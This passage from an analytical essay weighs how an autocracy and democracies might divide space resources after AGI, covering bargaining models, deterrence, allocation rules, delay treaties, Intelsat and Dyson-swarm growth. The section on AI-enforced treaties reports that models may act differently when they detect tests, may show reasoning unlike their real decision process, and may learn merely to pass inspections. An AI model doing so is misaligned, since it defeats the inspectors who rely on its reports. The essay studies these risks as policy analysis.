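The third row matters because an autocrat may care less about casualties. In the discussion of a 2026 post, *Superintelligence vs the second strike*, the post's author suggests that an authoritarian country would have fewer qualms than a democracy about sacrifices for long-term security. Automation could widen that difference, since a ruler with fully automated factories no longer needs people for production. The author worries mainly here about brinkmanship over new resources, where a demand for more of the Moon, for example, could lead to an accidental war.

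Each side might also come to lose less by fighting. *AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that powerful countries now gain more from trading with weak neighbours than from conquering them, because most of the value lies in what people produce and an occupation would destroy much of it. Once AI does the work, most of the value is in property, which is easier to steal. In the model, lower losses from war remove the leader's reason to be generous, though they don't give it more than its odds of winning would justify. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would then offer very little.

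The last row is the nuclear case, in which both sides would rather accept almost any division than fight. Here the model gives no reason to expect a share of 30% rather than 5% or 60%. Nuclear weapons might therefore prevent a war over space without keeping the division close to proportional.

### When a leader would rather share

The table treats every unit of resources as equally valuable, but a government might care far more about its first billion stars than its second. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) assumes that the US and China each care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In its scenario, without a deal, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other ends up with 1.

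If the odds are even, each side values this gamble at only 100 guaranteed units, or 1% of the total. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each side more than 1%, even ignoring the damage a war would do. They would still accept an even split unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92%. A side with a 99% chance would insist on about 91% of the total.

If the democracies have a 70% chance of winning and the autocracy has a 30% chance, the same calculation makes the gamble worth $10^{4 \times 0.7} \approx 631$ units to the democracies and $10^{4 \times 0.3} \approx 16$ to the autocracy. The autocracy would therefore settle for 0.2% of the total, and the democracies would let it have up to 94%. Both sides would prefer almost any split to fighting, so that preference does little to determine what share each gets.

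The split depends on how they bargain. If each side gets its minimum and they divide the rest equally, the autocracy gets 47%. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured here by how much each values the resources. That gives the autocracy 31%. In this model, Nash's rule gives each side a share close to its odds of winning, even when those odds are very uneven, which is probably the best formal support for expecting proportional division. But governments have no obligation to follow the rule, and it bases shares on the odds of winning rather than on output.

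The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about values. An autocrat who valued the last galaxy as much as the first would consider a 30% chance of everything as good as a guaranteed 30%. If the democracies felt the same way, the only gain from a deal would be avoiding the losses from fighting, as in the table.

A deal also has to survive changes in power. In Forethought's model, the resources left over after both sides receive their minimum fall from 98% of the total at even odds to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to about 9% when it has a 99% chance. If the powers agree on a 70–30 split and the democracies keep pulling ahead, they would do better by their own values to break the agreement once their chance of winning everything passes about 96%. The weaker side can foresee this, so a written agreement wouldn't reassure it much.

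Forethought suggests that the powers could instead grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches before they become large. This could work if each can see what the other is building, no single breach would be decisive, and both care enough about the future to give up a quick gain. But a power might be able to build a decisive technology in secret.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

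This view assumes that the weaker power can seriously harm the stronger one if the stronger one tries to take more than its share. If the weaker power has nuclear weapons, it could in principle threaten to destroy both countries unless it gets its share of the universe.

That threat is hard to take seriously if it concerns distant galaxies. A probe leaving the solar system doesn't hurt anyone on Earth. To carry out the threat, the weaker power's ruler would have to sacrifice the country, and probably the ruler's own life, over places that nobody alive will ever see. The stronger power knows this and would probably launch anyway, and the weaker power's ruler would then have every reason not to carry out the threat.

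A better reply is that the weaker power can make its threat earlier, over targets on or near Earth. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss how countries facing American dominance in space could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. None of these requires a country to destroy itself. Early solar collectors would be large, thin and fragile, so wrecking one might cost far less than building it. The weaker power's nuclear arsenal could then discourage the victim from retaliating too heavily, which is a more believable use for it than defending a claim to the stars.

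The closest existing debate is about whether states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for such dominance, creating a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the US as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone developed superintelligence. The second is that China would act forcefully enough to delay the American effort by at least six months, and the third is that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probability of all three is about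 25%.

These are one person's judgements about data centres rather than rockets, but most of the doubts apply to both. A would-be saboteur might fear retaliation, or believe it could catch up anyway. There may also be no obvious moment to act, because the leader could add computing power a little at a time, and in space it could add mines or collectors one by one. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, and that a country can show its limits by starting with cyberattacks and escalating slowly. History also gives some reason for caution. Only the US had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own.

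Launch sites may be easier to sabotage than AI projects in one respect, because a country can put computers underground or spread training across many sites, but it can't hide a rocket launch. However, sabotage has to keep working until there is a settlement, and the leader may need to get only one self-copying factory safely out of range.

Waiting hurts the weaker power in other ways too. Writing for Forethought in 2026, Davidson warns that the longer countries such as the UK and Japan wait to demand protection from a dominant US, the less leverage they will have. He wants them to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, mainly because it strengthens their negotiating position.

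That ability might not last. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss how AI might help a country find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down the missiles. They also argue that even if deterrence survives, AI could encourage arms races and shorten the time leaders have to respond.

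*Superintelligence vs the second strike* doubts that a first strike could destroy every silo, bomber and submarine, since decoys and camouflage are cheap. But a strike might destroy enough of them for missile defences to stop the rest. The leading country could also avoid nuclear retaliation by making a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. The post concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a country more time, which helps only if it has enough AI to develop better ways of striking back. If that's right, deterrence most helps autocracies that are nearly keeping up in AI, and they would probably have got a fair share of space anyway.

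Leaders may also hold back voluntarily. In the same November podcast, Parrack expects the US to build the means to dominate space but choose not to use it. That would benefit an autocratic rival, though the rival would be unwise to rely on US restraint.

### Resisting conquest is different from getting a share

The foresight argument gives more reason to expect weaker powers to survive than to expect them to get proportional shares. Governments care a great deal about not being overthrown, but it is less clear that they would take similar risks to gain an extra billion galaxies.

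Davidson suggests that middle powers ask the US to design superintelligence that will refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Even with that protection, the US could outgrow them economically, and their share of the world's resources could shrink towards zero while their citizens were very rich and lived freely. He thinks the US might agree because it would give up little that it wants. Making the promise binding might be harder, since the US would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI.

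An autocrat might well accept the same bargain. If the ruler mainly wants to stay in power at home, a secure country and 1% of space would be much better than a serious risk of losing both. Only a ruler with large ambitions beyond Earth would hold out for 30%, and this would work only if the leading power believed those ambitions were sincere.

Rivals could also force the leader to make concessions it would never have offered freely. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* includes a scenario in which a nuclear power is caught secretly seeking dominance, and the other nuclear powers threaten it until it joins a multinational AI project that puts them on equal terms. For that to happen in space, the others would need to discover the programme while they could still stop it, and to agree on what they wanted.

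### Proportional to what, and when

Proportional division can make a temporary lead permanent, as in Davidson's 90% example for Forethought. Britain's lead in the industrial revolution faded as other countries adopted its technology. If Britain had claimed a share of the solar system in proportion to its output at its peak, it would have kept that share after losing its lead.

An autocracy could end up in that position even if it began with much less than half the world's resources. Suppose it has 30% of the workers, machines and materials, and discovers how to get 21 times as much output as its rivals can from the same inputs. It now produces 90% of world output (6.3 units against 0.7). Suppose also that the rivals copy its methods so well that each year the ratio between the two sides' productivity falls to its square root, from 21 to about 4.6, then 2.1, then 1.5. For simplicity, assume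 nothing else changes. If the two sides divide space in proportion to output, the autocracy's permanent share depends on when they divide it.

| When the powers divide space | Autocracy's output per unit of input, relative to rivals | Autocracy's permanent share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 30% |
| Immediately after it | 21 | 90% |
| One year later | 4.6 | 66% |
| Two years later | 2.1 | 48% |
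| Three years later | 1.5 | 39% |
| Long afterwards | 1 | 30% |

Every row shows a proportional division, and the autocracy never takes more than its output would justify, yet its share of space varies threefold across the rows.

The date is also open to dispute. Large-scale settlement might begin with the first self-copying mine on an asteroid, the first large array of collectors around the Sun, or the first probes to other stars, and these events could be years of fast growth apart. A power that had just pulled ahead would want to divide the resources immediately. In this example, its rivals would gain about half of all the resources by persuading it to wait three years.

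## The view that the division should be agreed, or put off

In the last example, an autocracy's permanent share of space ranged from 30% to 90% depending only on the year the powers divided it. Few people would defend this way of deciding who owns billions of galaxies. On a third view, governments should choose the shares deliberately, or leave space unsettled until they are better able to choose.

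Waiting sacrifices very little. By Ord's figures, a century's delay would lose about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, whereas moving the autocracy's share by ten percentage points would change who controls 2 billion of them. A century of the Sun's light would also go unused, but the Sun has about 5 billion years left, so the loss is one part in 50 million. Even a slight improvement in the division would easily outweigh the losses from a century of negotiation. The main losers would be people alive today who wanted to be richer sooner, though Earth has room for a lot of growth.

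Racing may also favour the wrong winners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that fast industrial growth could reward whoever is most willing to grab newly valuable resources, and that tends to be the least scrupulous. A country's ability to build launchers quickly and launch first is no evidence that it would use a galaxy well.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives two reasons why rules for space matter. The first is the danger Davidson describes, that a country or company could seize the solar system's unclaimed resources and then dominate everyone else without fighting. The second is that almost everything anyone will ever use lies outside the solar system, so how people allocate it could shape the future for an extremely long time.

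These dangers need different rules. A country could obey a limit on how much sunlight it may collect and still send a 30-gram replicator to another galaxy. A ban on interstellar launches would cover the replicator, but it wouldn't stop a country from surrounding the Sun with collectors.

MacAskill doubts that governments will choose to delay. He thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", in which whoever grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Leaders may realise that large-scale settlement is coming only a few years before it happens.

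### What each rule would give an autocracy

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the world has 8 billion people in 40 states. One state is an autocracy with 1.6 billion people (20% of the total) and 30% of world output. The other 39 are democracies that act together. Once settlement begins, output on both sides doubles every year.

| Rule | Autocracy's share | Reachable galaxies | What could change the share |
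|---|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | 30% | 6 billion | 46% if it starts a year early, 18% if a year late |
| Auction in many small lots | 30% | 6 billion | 46% if it bids twice as large a fraction of its output |
| Equal shares per state | 2.5% | 500 million | 20% if it splits into ten states |
| Equal shares per person | 20% | 4 billion | 60% if it creates 8 billion digital people and they count |
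| Division by direction | Negotiable | 6 billion for 30% of the sky | The size of the sector it can bargain for |

A finders-keepers rule rewards an early start and a bigger effort. An auction also favours whoever is strong at the time, even if it looks more orderly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that the richest bidders could use an auction to make their economic power permanent.

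The result also depends on the size of the lots. If there are millions of lots and each side spends a tenth of its output, the autocracy buys 30% of them. If the whole reachable universe is a single lot, the democracies can win it by bidding slightly more than the autocracy can afford. An auction at least raises money. If everyone on Earth got an equal share of the proceeds from the small lots, the autocracy would pay 30% of the total and its people would receive 20%.

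Equal shares per state would be very bad for a large autocracy. Its ruler could respond by turning ten provinces into nominally independent states, which would together hold 10 of the resulting 49 shares. The Soviet Union did something similar at the United Nations, where Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats.

A rule of equal shares per person has to specify who counts, and MacAskill asks about past and future generations and digital people. Counting digital people could undermine the rule, because a country could create them to increase its share. If the autocracy created 8 billion and the democracies created none, the autocracy would have 9.6 billion of the world's 16 billion people. Counting only people alive on the day of the agreement would prevent this. Even then, the autocracy's citizens might not benefit much from their shares, since a ruler who controlled everything else at home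 would presumably control their galaxies too.

The powers could also divide the sky, with each free to settle whatever lay in its own directions. On the largest scales, the density of galaxies is about the same in every direction, so a cone covering 30% of the sky would contain about 30% of the reachable galaxies. The powers would still have to bargain over the size of each cone. But if they kept to the agreement, neither would lose anything to the other by launching late, so they would have no reason to race. The method works badly at shorter distances, because more than nine-tenths of the Milky Way's stars lie in the half of the sky centred on the middle of the galaxy, and planets and solar collectors pass through many directions as they orbit.

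Even before anyone manipulates the rules, the autocracy's share ranges from 2.5% to 30% depending on the rule, a difference of 5.5 billion galaxies. Each power will prefer the rule that favours it. This is a reason to choose the rule early, while nobody knows who will gain from it, even if the division is made later.

A loose limit might be easier to agree on. In a note to his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that no single country or company should be able to use most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the reachable stars and galaxies, before the end of the century. In the invented example, this rule would keep the autocracy below half but wouldn't restrict 39 democracies acting together. The autocracy would probably want the limit to cover alliances too.

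### Ways to wait

MacAskill's proposals for delay range from informal norms to outright bans on owning or using certain kinds or amounts of space resources. A milder version of the ban would let a country use them once other governments had approved. He credits Ord with suggesting a clause for any new space law or treaty. The clause would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only if others could verify that the purpose was scientific.

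The exception for science could make the ban worthless. The probes MacAskill describes in Forethought's essay on path-dependence would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A machine that can build a telescope array can build other things, and its owner could send it new orders long after inspectors had approved the launch. Honest governments could also benefit from being able to send instructions after launch. They might launch probes jointly and decide who gets the destinations while the probes are on their way.

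Some of MacAskill's proposed agreements would take effect only after a trigger, which could be an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress) or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The main attraction is that governments who consider rapid settlement a fantasy should expect to lose nothing by signing.

However, the warning might be short. Growing from 1% to 100% of the size of Earth's economy takes fewer than seven doublings, so if space industry doubled every month while Earth's economy stood still, it would overtake Earth's within seven months of the trigger.

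The definitions would need care too. Common estimates of the space economy already come to about half a percent of world output, but they include satellite television and navigation services used on the ground. Governments could argue for a long time about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Some might cite METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as evidence, which others might dismiss.

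The most ambitious proposal is a long reflection, a period with little danger or urgency in which people work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. The AI slowdowns proposed in 2026 might seem to provide one. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal for the US and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040.

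Yet even in that scenario the economy roughly doubles every year. If energy use grew at the same rate, after ten years it would equal roughly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and industry would soon have strong reasons to move into space. A slowdown in AI might therefore provide an extra decade or two, but a long reflection would need a separate agreement about space.

### Temporary terms and Intelsat

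A government is more likely to accept terms it dislikes if they will expire. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renew them. The limit could also be a set amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if AI packed decades of change into a few months.

His precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar examine its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work.) The US could have built the network alone, but in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

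The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. It still needed some support from allies, because the most important decisions required another 12.5% of the votes. In return for these favourable terms, the US promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US at 40%.

Both sides had good reasons to accept this. The US wanted to move quickly and control the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. The Europeans expected America's technical lead to shrink, so they thought they would get a better deal by renegotiating later.

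Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for a deal among allies, but much less so for one between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small system of its own in 1971. The bargain also depended on everyone expecting the leader's advantage to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the US might be less willing to make such a bargain if its dominance were growing, and Davidson's growth model predicts that an AI leader's dominance would grow.

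Interim terms are also riskier when a decision is hard to reverse. Intelsat's members could change in 1973 how they ran their satellites, but nobody could call back probes that had left for other galaxies under a temporary agreement. Such terms suit asteroid mining and solar collectors better than intergalactic launches. Even in those cases, MacAskill worries in a note to his Forethought essay that powers might spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal. He still preferred Intelsat as the model for an international AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

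### Treaties that AI would enforce

An agreement to divide galaxies would achieve little if one power could break it once it was far ahead. MacAskill thinks AI could make such agreements binding. Two countries would write a treaty and train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it. They would design every military and police AI in both countries to obey the treaty and to stop anyone from building forces that didn't. A ruler who wanted to break the treaty would then have no army that would help. The countries would also keep copies of the original AI in many places and occasionally restart one to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

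In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey their own government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting on an order, an agent would look for the relevant clauses, compare plausible readings, and estimate how likely the action was to be a breach. It would refuse if the risk was too high, as it would if a ruler told it to launch more probes than the treaty allowed.

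Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. Such inspections have hindered arms control because the access inspectors need can also reveal military secrets.

An agreement would still require some inspection. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* mentions that agreements made before anyone has AGI could cover space settlement, and sets out terms that would make them more credible. A neutral third party, bound to secrecy, would inspect each side's advanced AIs and how they were trained. The AIs would be instructed to treat the agreement as binding on them, and unclear clauses would be interpreted against whoever wanted more freedom.

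The inspectors would need to know that they had found every advanced AI, that each one in use was the same as the one they had tested, and that it would behave the same way outside the tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would partly address the first problem by having governments track AI chips and what people use them for.

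The other problems are harder. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that their written reasoning may not show how they reached a decision. MacAskill's scheme relies on future advances that would let inspectors work out an AI's goals from its internal workings. Without those advances, a power might be entrusting its security to an AI that had only learned to pass inspections.

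If the technology worked, it could also make threats more believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this point about commitments between AI systems in general. A ruler who would never choose to start a nuclear war over distant galaxies might be able to build an arsenal that would start one automatically unless the ruler's country got 40% of the galaxies.

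### Cheating, and honest delay

A ban only restrains the parties that comply with it. MacAskill raises this problem for agreements to slow AI, noting that if the US slowed down, China could speed up, and progress might be so fast that China overtook the US before anyone noticed.

Under a ban on space industry, the gain from cheating depends on how many times the cheat's space industry doubles before its rivals find out. Suppose the invented autocracy cheats while all other industry stands still, and everyone grows at the same rate once the cheating is discovered. If the autocracy could secretly use its entire industry to expand into space, a head start of half a doubling would raise its share from 30% to 38%, and six doublings would raise it to 96%. But nobody could hide a whole economy. If the autocracy hid 1% of its industry, six doublings would raise its share to only 41%, and ten would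 raise it to 83%. Inspectors could therefore miss a small programme for a few doublings, which might take several years or only several months, without letting the cheat gain much.

MacAskill replies that the choice would come up repeatedly, so each side could retaliate if the other cheated. The US could pledge to limit the new power generation it builds each year and keep its word, and China could then do the same. He expects spies to discover most cheating. He also thinks the leaders of both countries would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because such rapid change could threaten their own positions. His argument is fairly convincing for power stations, which are large and slow to build, but much less so for a decisive technology that one side could build in secret.

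Delay can also change the division even if every power is honest. If the powers agree to wait and then divide space in proportion to output, whichever grows faster in the meantime gains a larger share. Under Davidson's model, the autocracy's share could fall from 30% to less than 1%, so the autocracy would be foolish to accept a ban that left the shares undecided. If it could reinvest more of its output and grow faster than the democracies, the democracies would object instead.

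The powers could fix the shares now and postpone only the settlement, but they would then be making the decision that the delay was meant to postpone. As a compromise, they could guarantee each side a minimum share, such as 10%, and leave the rest undecided.

No such deal was close in 2026. American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI in September, and the Center for American Progress warned that nobody should expect even an AI treaty from the meeting.

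### Whether a guaranteed share would entrench the autocracy

A guaranteed share could help keep a dictatorship in power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, and warns that this could be catastrophic if the goals were badly chosen and too rigid. It also lists foreign intervention among the things that made past regimes unstable. A treaty that gave a dictator 20% of the reachable universe, and bound every army to respect that claim, would remove this source of instability. The treaty might even last after both sides had come to regret it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note.

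Supporters of a deal can reply that the alternative may be worse. Under finders keepers, the hypothetical autocracy gets 30% of the resources and nobody else has a say in how it uses them. The democracies might prefer to give it 20% with conditions. For example, MacAskill asks whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer terribly, and a treaty could forbid that everywhere.

A treaty could also give the shares to people instead of governments, with a trustee holding the autocracy's 20% until its citizens were free to decide how to use it. But a dictator would have little reason to sign such a treaty, and might evade it. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship could design its population to support the regime, and those citizens would freely choose to hand over their galaxies.

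A temporary share would leave more room for change, but anything the autocracy built during the first term would strengthen its position when the share was renegotiated.

Each condition also makes a race more attractive to the autocracy. Even an unconditional 20% share would appeal to it only if it expected to get less under finders keepers. In the invented example, ignoring the risk of war, it would have to expect to start more than nine months late. The autocracy would refuse if it thought it could keep up. If it knew it was falling behind, it might agree at once, but the democracies would then have less reason to offer it anything.

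## Whether a lead inside the solar system can shut rivals out

How much an autocracy would lose by starting late in space, or gain by starting early, depends on how fast industry there can double. Most discussions use a Dyson swarm as their example, because the Sun is by far the largest source of energy in the solar system and each new solar collector in the swarm can help build the next.

### How a swarm pays for its own growth

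Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for building their swarm out of Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and metal and fire them into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories in orbit turn this material into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so the machines can launch more.

The schedule assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and half of the material is usable. It also allows five years to turn the material into collectors and move them into the right orbits. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and they do about 99% of the mining in the last four years.

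The five-year delay matters far more than the supply of energy. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, and the finished swarm weighs about 4 kilograms per square metre. Each square metre of collector can therefore lift the material for another one in less than three days, but it then has to wait five years for the new one to start working. If each square metre can lift the material for $g$ new ones a year, and processing takes $\tau$ years, the swarm's growth rate $r$ settles at the solution of

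$$r = g\,e^{-r\tau}$$

Here $g$ is about 134. The table shows what happens if only the processing time changes.

| Time to turn mined material into working collectors | Swarm doubles every | Size of leader's swarm relative to a rival's that starts a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 8.5 months | 2.7 to 1 |
| One year | 2.3 months | 37 to 1 |
| One month | 12 days | About 3 billion to 1 |

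Armstrong and Sandberg cautiously assumed five years. Some people who have studied the problem since think advanced robots might need only days or weeks. Nobody has designed the factories in enough detail to say who is right, but the answer determines whether a one-year lead gives the leader a comfortable majority or practically everything.

### What a head start is worth

The same calculation works for any industry that copies itself. If two powers begin with the same amount of machinery, the earlier formula for a late start reduces to

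$$\frac{\text{leader's holdings}}{\text{follower's holdings}} = 2^{L/D}$$

where $L$ is the length of the lead and $D$ is the doubling time. When nothing is left to claim, this ratio becomes the final division.

| Lead | Industry doubles every month | Every 8.5 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Six months | 64 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| One year | 4,096 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

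With a one-year lead and monthly doublings, the leader gets 99.98% of the total. With a one-month lead and yearly doublings, it gets about 51%.

An autocracy that starts with 30% of the world's industry needs a longer lead. A lead of 1.2 doublings would give it half of the solar system, and 4.4 doublings would give it 90%. If industry doubled every month, these leads would be about five weeks and four and a half months. If it doubled every year, they would be about fifteen months and four and a half years.

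The autocracy could also get ahead by spending more. Sending ten times as much machinery at the start equals 3.3 doublings of growth. This makes up for starting more than three years late if the machinery doubles yearly, but only about 100 days late if it doubles monthly. Heavy early spending therefore gains more time when growth is slower.

So a government can't judge a rival's lead without some idea of the doubling time. RAND warns that governments could overreact to a lead that would have faded or underestimate one that will last.

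The formula also assumes that both sides keep doubling until the end, but heat might prevent this. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* compares the power used on Mercury under Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule with the heat the planet can radiate. Near the end, the machines use about 10²⁴ watts. To radiate that much heat, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000.

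Growth would therefore stall after about two decades. Dismantling the planet at the highest power that heat allowed would take about 50 years if the equipment could work at 4,000 kelvin. At 2,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature at which iron and many rocks melt, it would take about 850 years.

A stall like this would make a lead much less valuable. Suppose two powers mine different bodies, quickly reach the fastest rate that heat allows, and then dig at that rate for 50 years. A one-year lead would give the leader only about 50.5% of what the two dig up, however fast both had grown before.

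The leader could avoid the stall by moving on to asteroids before Mercury overheated, because thousands of separate bodies can shed heat much more easily than one planet. Lighter collectors would help too. The Mercury design allows for iron half a millimetre thick on average, but Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. Without the struts, film for the whole swarm would weigh about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or roughly a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass. Heat is therefore a serious problem for the 31-year schedule, but weaker evidence that fast growth in space is impossible.

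### The case that one power could take the Sun

In 2025 a space-governance researcher built on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule to argue that a single power might gain control of the Sun's energy. The researcher divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. Rivals first compete for control of the Earth, using AI or self-copying machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the solar system by building Dyson swarms, and if nobody wins that, they compete for the galaxy. The researcher guesses that the contest for the Earth determines about 70% of how the long-term future turns out, the contest for the solar system about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing, partly because whoever controlled the Sun could prevent others from launching to the stars.

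In the researcher's model of two rival builders, the one that starts first has about five times the other's energy after roughly 36 years. With a doubling time of 8.5 months, a fivefold gap would require a lead of about 20 months.

The cost of catching up also rises fast. Four years after the feedback between collectors and mining begins, the first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area, and after five years about 150 times. To draw level at the four-year mark, a rival would need to start with 80 times the first builder's initial investment, or $40 billion if the first builder had spent $500 million. It might also struggle to manufacture and launch that much equipment in time. A large state could raise $40 billion, but if it waited another four years and growth continued at the same average pace, it would need about $3.2 trillion.

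Even an unfinished swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply about 3.8 × 10²³ watts. That is about 20 billion times the 18.5 trillion watts that people used on average in 2019, or about 7 billion times after the conversion losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The researcher's figure of 700 million times is much too low. A builder at this stage would need only ten more doublings to finish. It could use its extra energy to attack a rival with lasers or missiles, though the researcher admits that it's unclear exactly how this would work.

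The researcher thinks the most likely route begins with a business rather than a plan for conquest. In this scenario, AI speeds up robotics from about 2030, and one or two companies dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar collectors from what it mines, about five years before anyone else. If the number of collectors doubles every 8.5 months, a five-year lead gives the company about 130 times as many as its nearest rival. An autocracy could take the same route through a state mining company, and it might find it easier than a democracy would to fund years of losses.

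Rivals around the Sun might also block each other's sunlight. Collectors near the Sun shade those farther out, so each side would have a reason to build closer in, stopping only where collectors would get too hot to work. The researcher thinks this makes several powers less likely to end up sharing the Sun.

Shading a rival's solar collectors doesn't clearly favour whoever starts first. A flat collector that absorbs all the light it receives and gives off heat from both faces would reach about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance from the Sun. It would reach 1,000 kelvin at a little over a quarter of that distance, where a complete shell around the Sun needs only 8% as much area as one at Mercury's distance. A latecomer whose collectors could stand the heat might therefore build closer to the Sun and block the light from a much larger, older swarm. The older swarm's owner would see this coming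 and would probably treat it as an attack.

The 70–30 split is a personal guess, and Earth's share might be larger, given the argument about growth on Earth. If one bloc could get far ahead while using only 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, it could win before anyone had built much around the Sun.

### Whether a rival would fall that far behind

The argument that rivals with self-copying machines would all start using them at once is stronger if we count growth on Earth, because a power that launches late may already have been using its machines there.

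Suppose the leader puts 1,000 tonnes of self-copying machinery on an asteroid. The follower uses the same technology to expand its factories on Earth, and both stocks of machinery double at the same rate. After ten doublings, the leader has about a million tonnes. The follower can make a million tonnes too, and could launch it for about $50 billion at $50 a kilogram, a price that reusable rockets might reach. After twenty doublings, the leader has about a billion tonnes, and launching as much would cost the follower about $50 trillion. The follower could therefore put off launching for about ten doublings without losing much, but probably not for twenty.

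This helps only a follower that already has the machines, not one that is still trying to invent them.

Rivals could also fall behind because, the researcher suggests, a first mover could disguise the early stages of a swarm as ordinary asteroid mining. The collectors would be so thin that telescopes on Earth would hardly see them edge-on, and the Sun's glare could hide work on its far side. But the researcher gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could do this, and doubts that the disguise would last long.

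Solar collectors seem hard to hide physically. A collector has to face the Sun, so in most orbits it would be edge-on to the Earth only briefly, and a telescope elsewhere in the solar system could view it from another angle. A large swarm would be almost impossible to miss, since its collectors would cover about 80 times the area of the Earth's surface when it was only a millionth complete.

But by that stage, the first mover would be about 35 doublings past its original square kilometre and only 20 from finishing. Rivals would need to react much earlier, when they could see only a modest mine with some solar panels. They could detect the mine easily enough, but they would also have to work out its purpose, which its owner might not yet have decided.

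A secret start would also be difficult because so much of the technology is missing. Nobody has run an automated mine in space, refined metal there on a large scale, or beamed significant power between planets. The groups working on these problems are mostly small, separate and short of money, and rivals would notice a programme big enough to bring the groups together.

These gaps are a good reason to doubt the researcher's estimate that someone could begin building a swarm between 2035 and 2060, but a weaker reason to expect rivals to start at the same time. Suppose that self-copying industry needs fifty inventions, and two powers have the same forty-nine. Whichever finds the last one first can start copying while the other cannot. If its machines double every month, keeping that invention secret for six months would give it a 64 to 1 lead in machines. The last invention might be software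 or a way of purifying some metal, which would be much easier to keep secret than a rocket programme.

Better engineering studies could narrow the range of doubling times. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, praises Armstrong and Sandberg's work and calls for more like it, with explicit assumptions about AI. For example, a study might estimate how much sooner a technology would arrive with many AIs that matched human abilities and worked a hundred times faster. A study like that of an asteroid factory would be especially useful, because the two sides of this dispute disagree mainly about how long such a factory would take to copy itself and how soon rivals would have one.

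### Keeping rivals on the ground

After leaving Earth, a leader might try to lengthen its lead by *launch denial*, which means preventing others from leaving too. Debris in orbit is one possible obstacle to their launches. Even small fragments can destroy a spacecraft, and collisions create more fragments, so debris could keep building up after people stopped adding to it.

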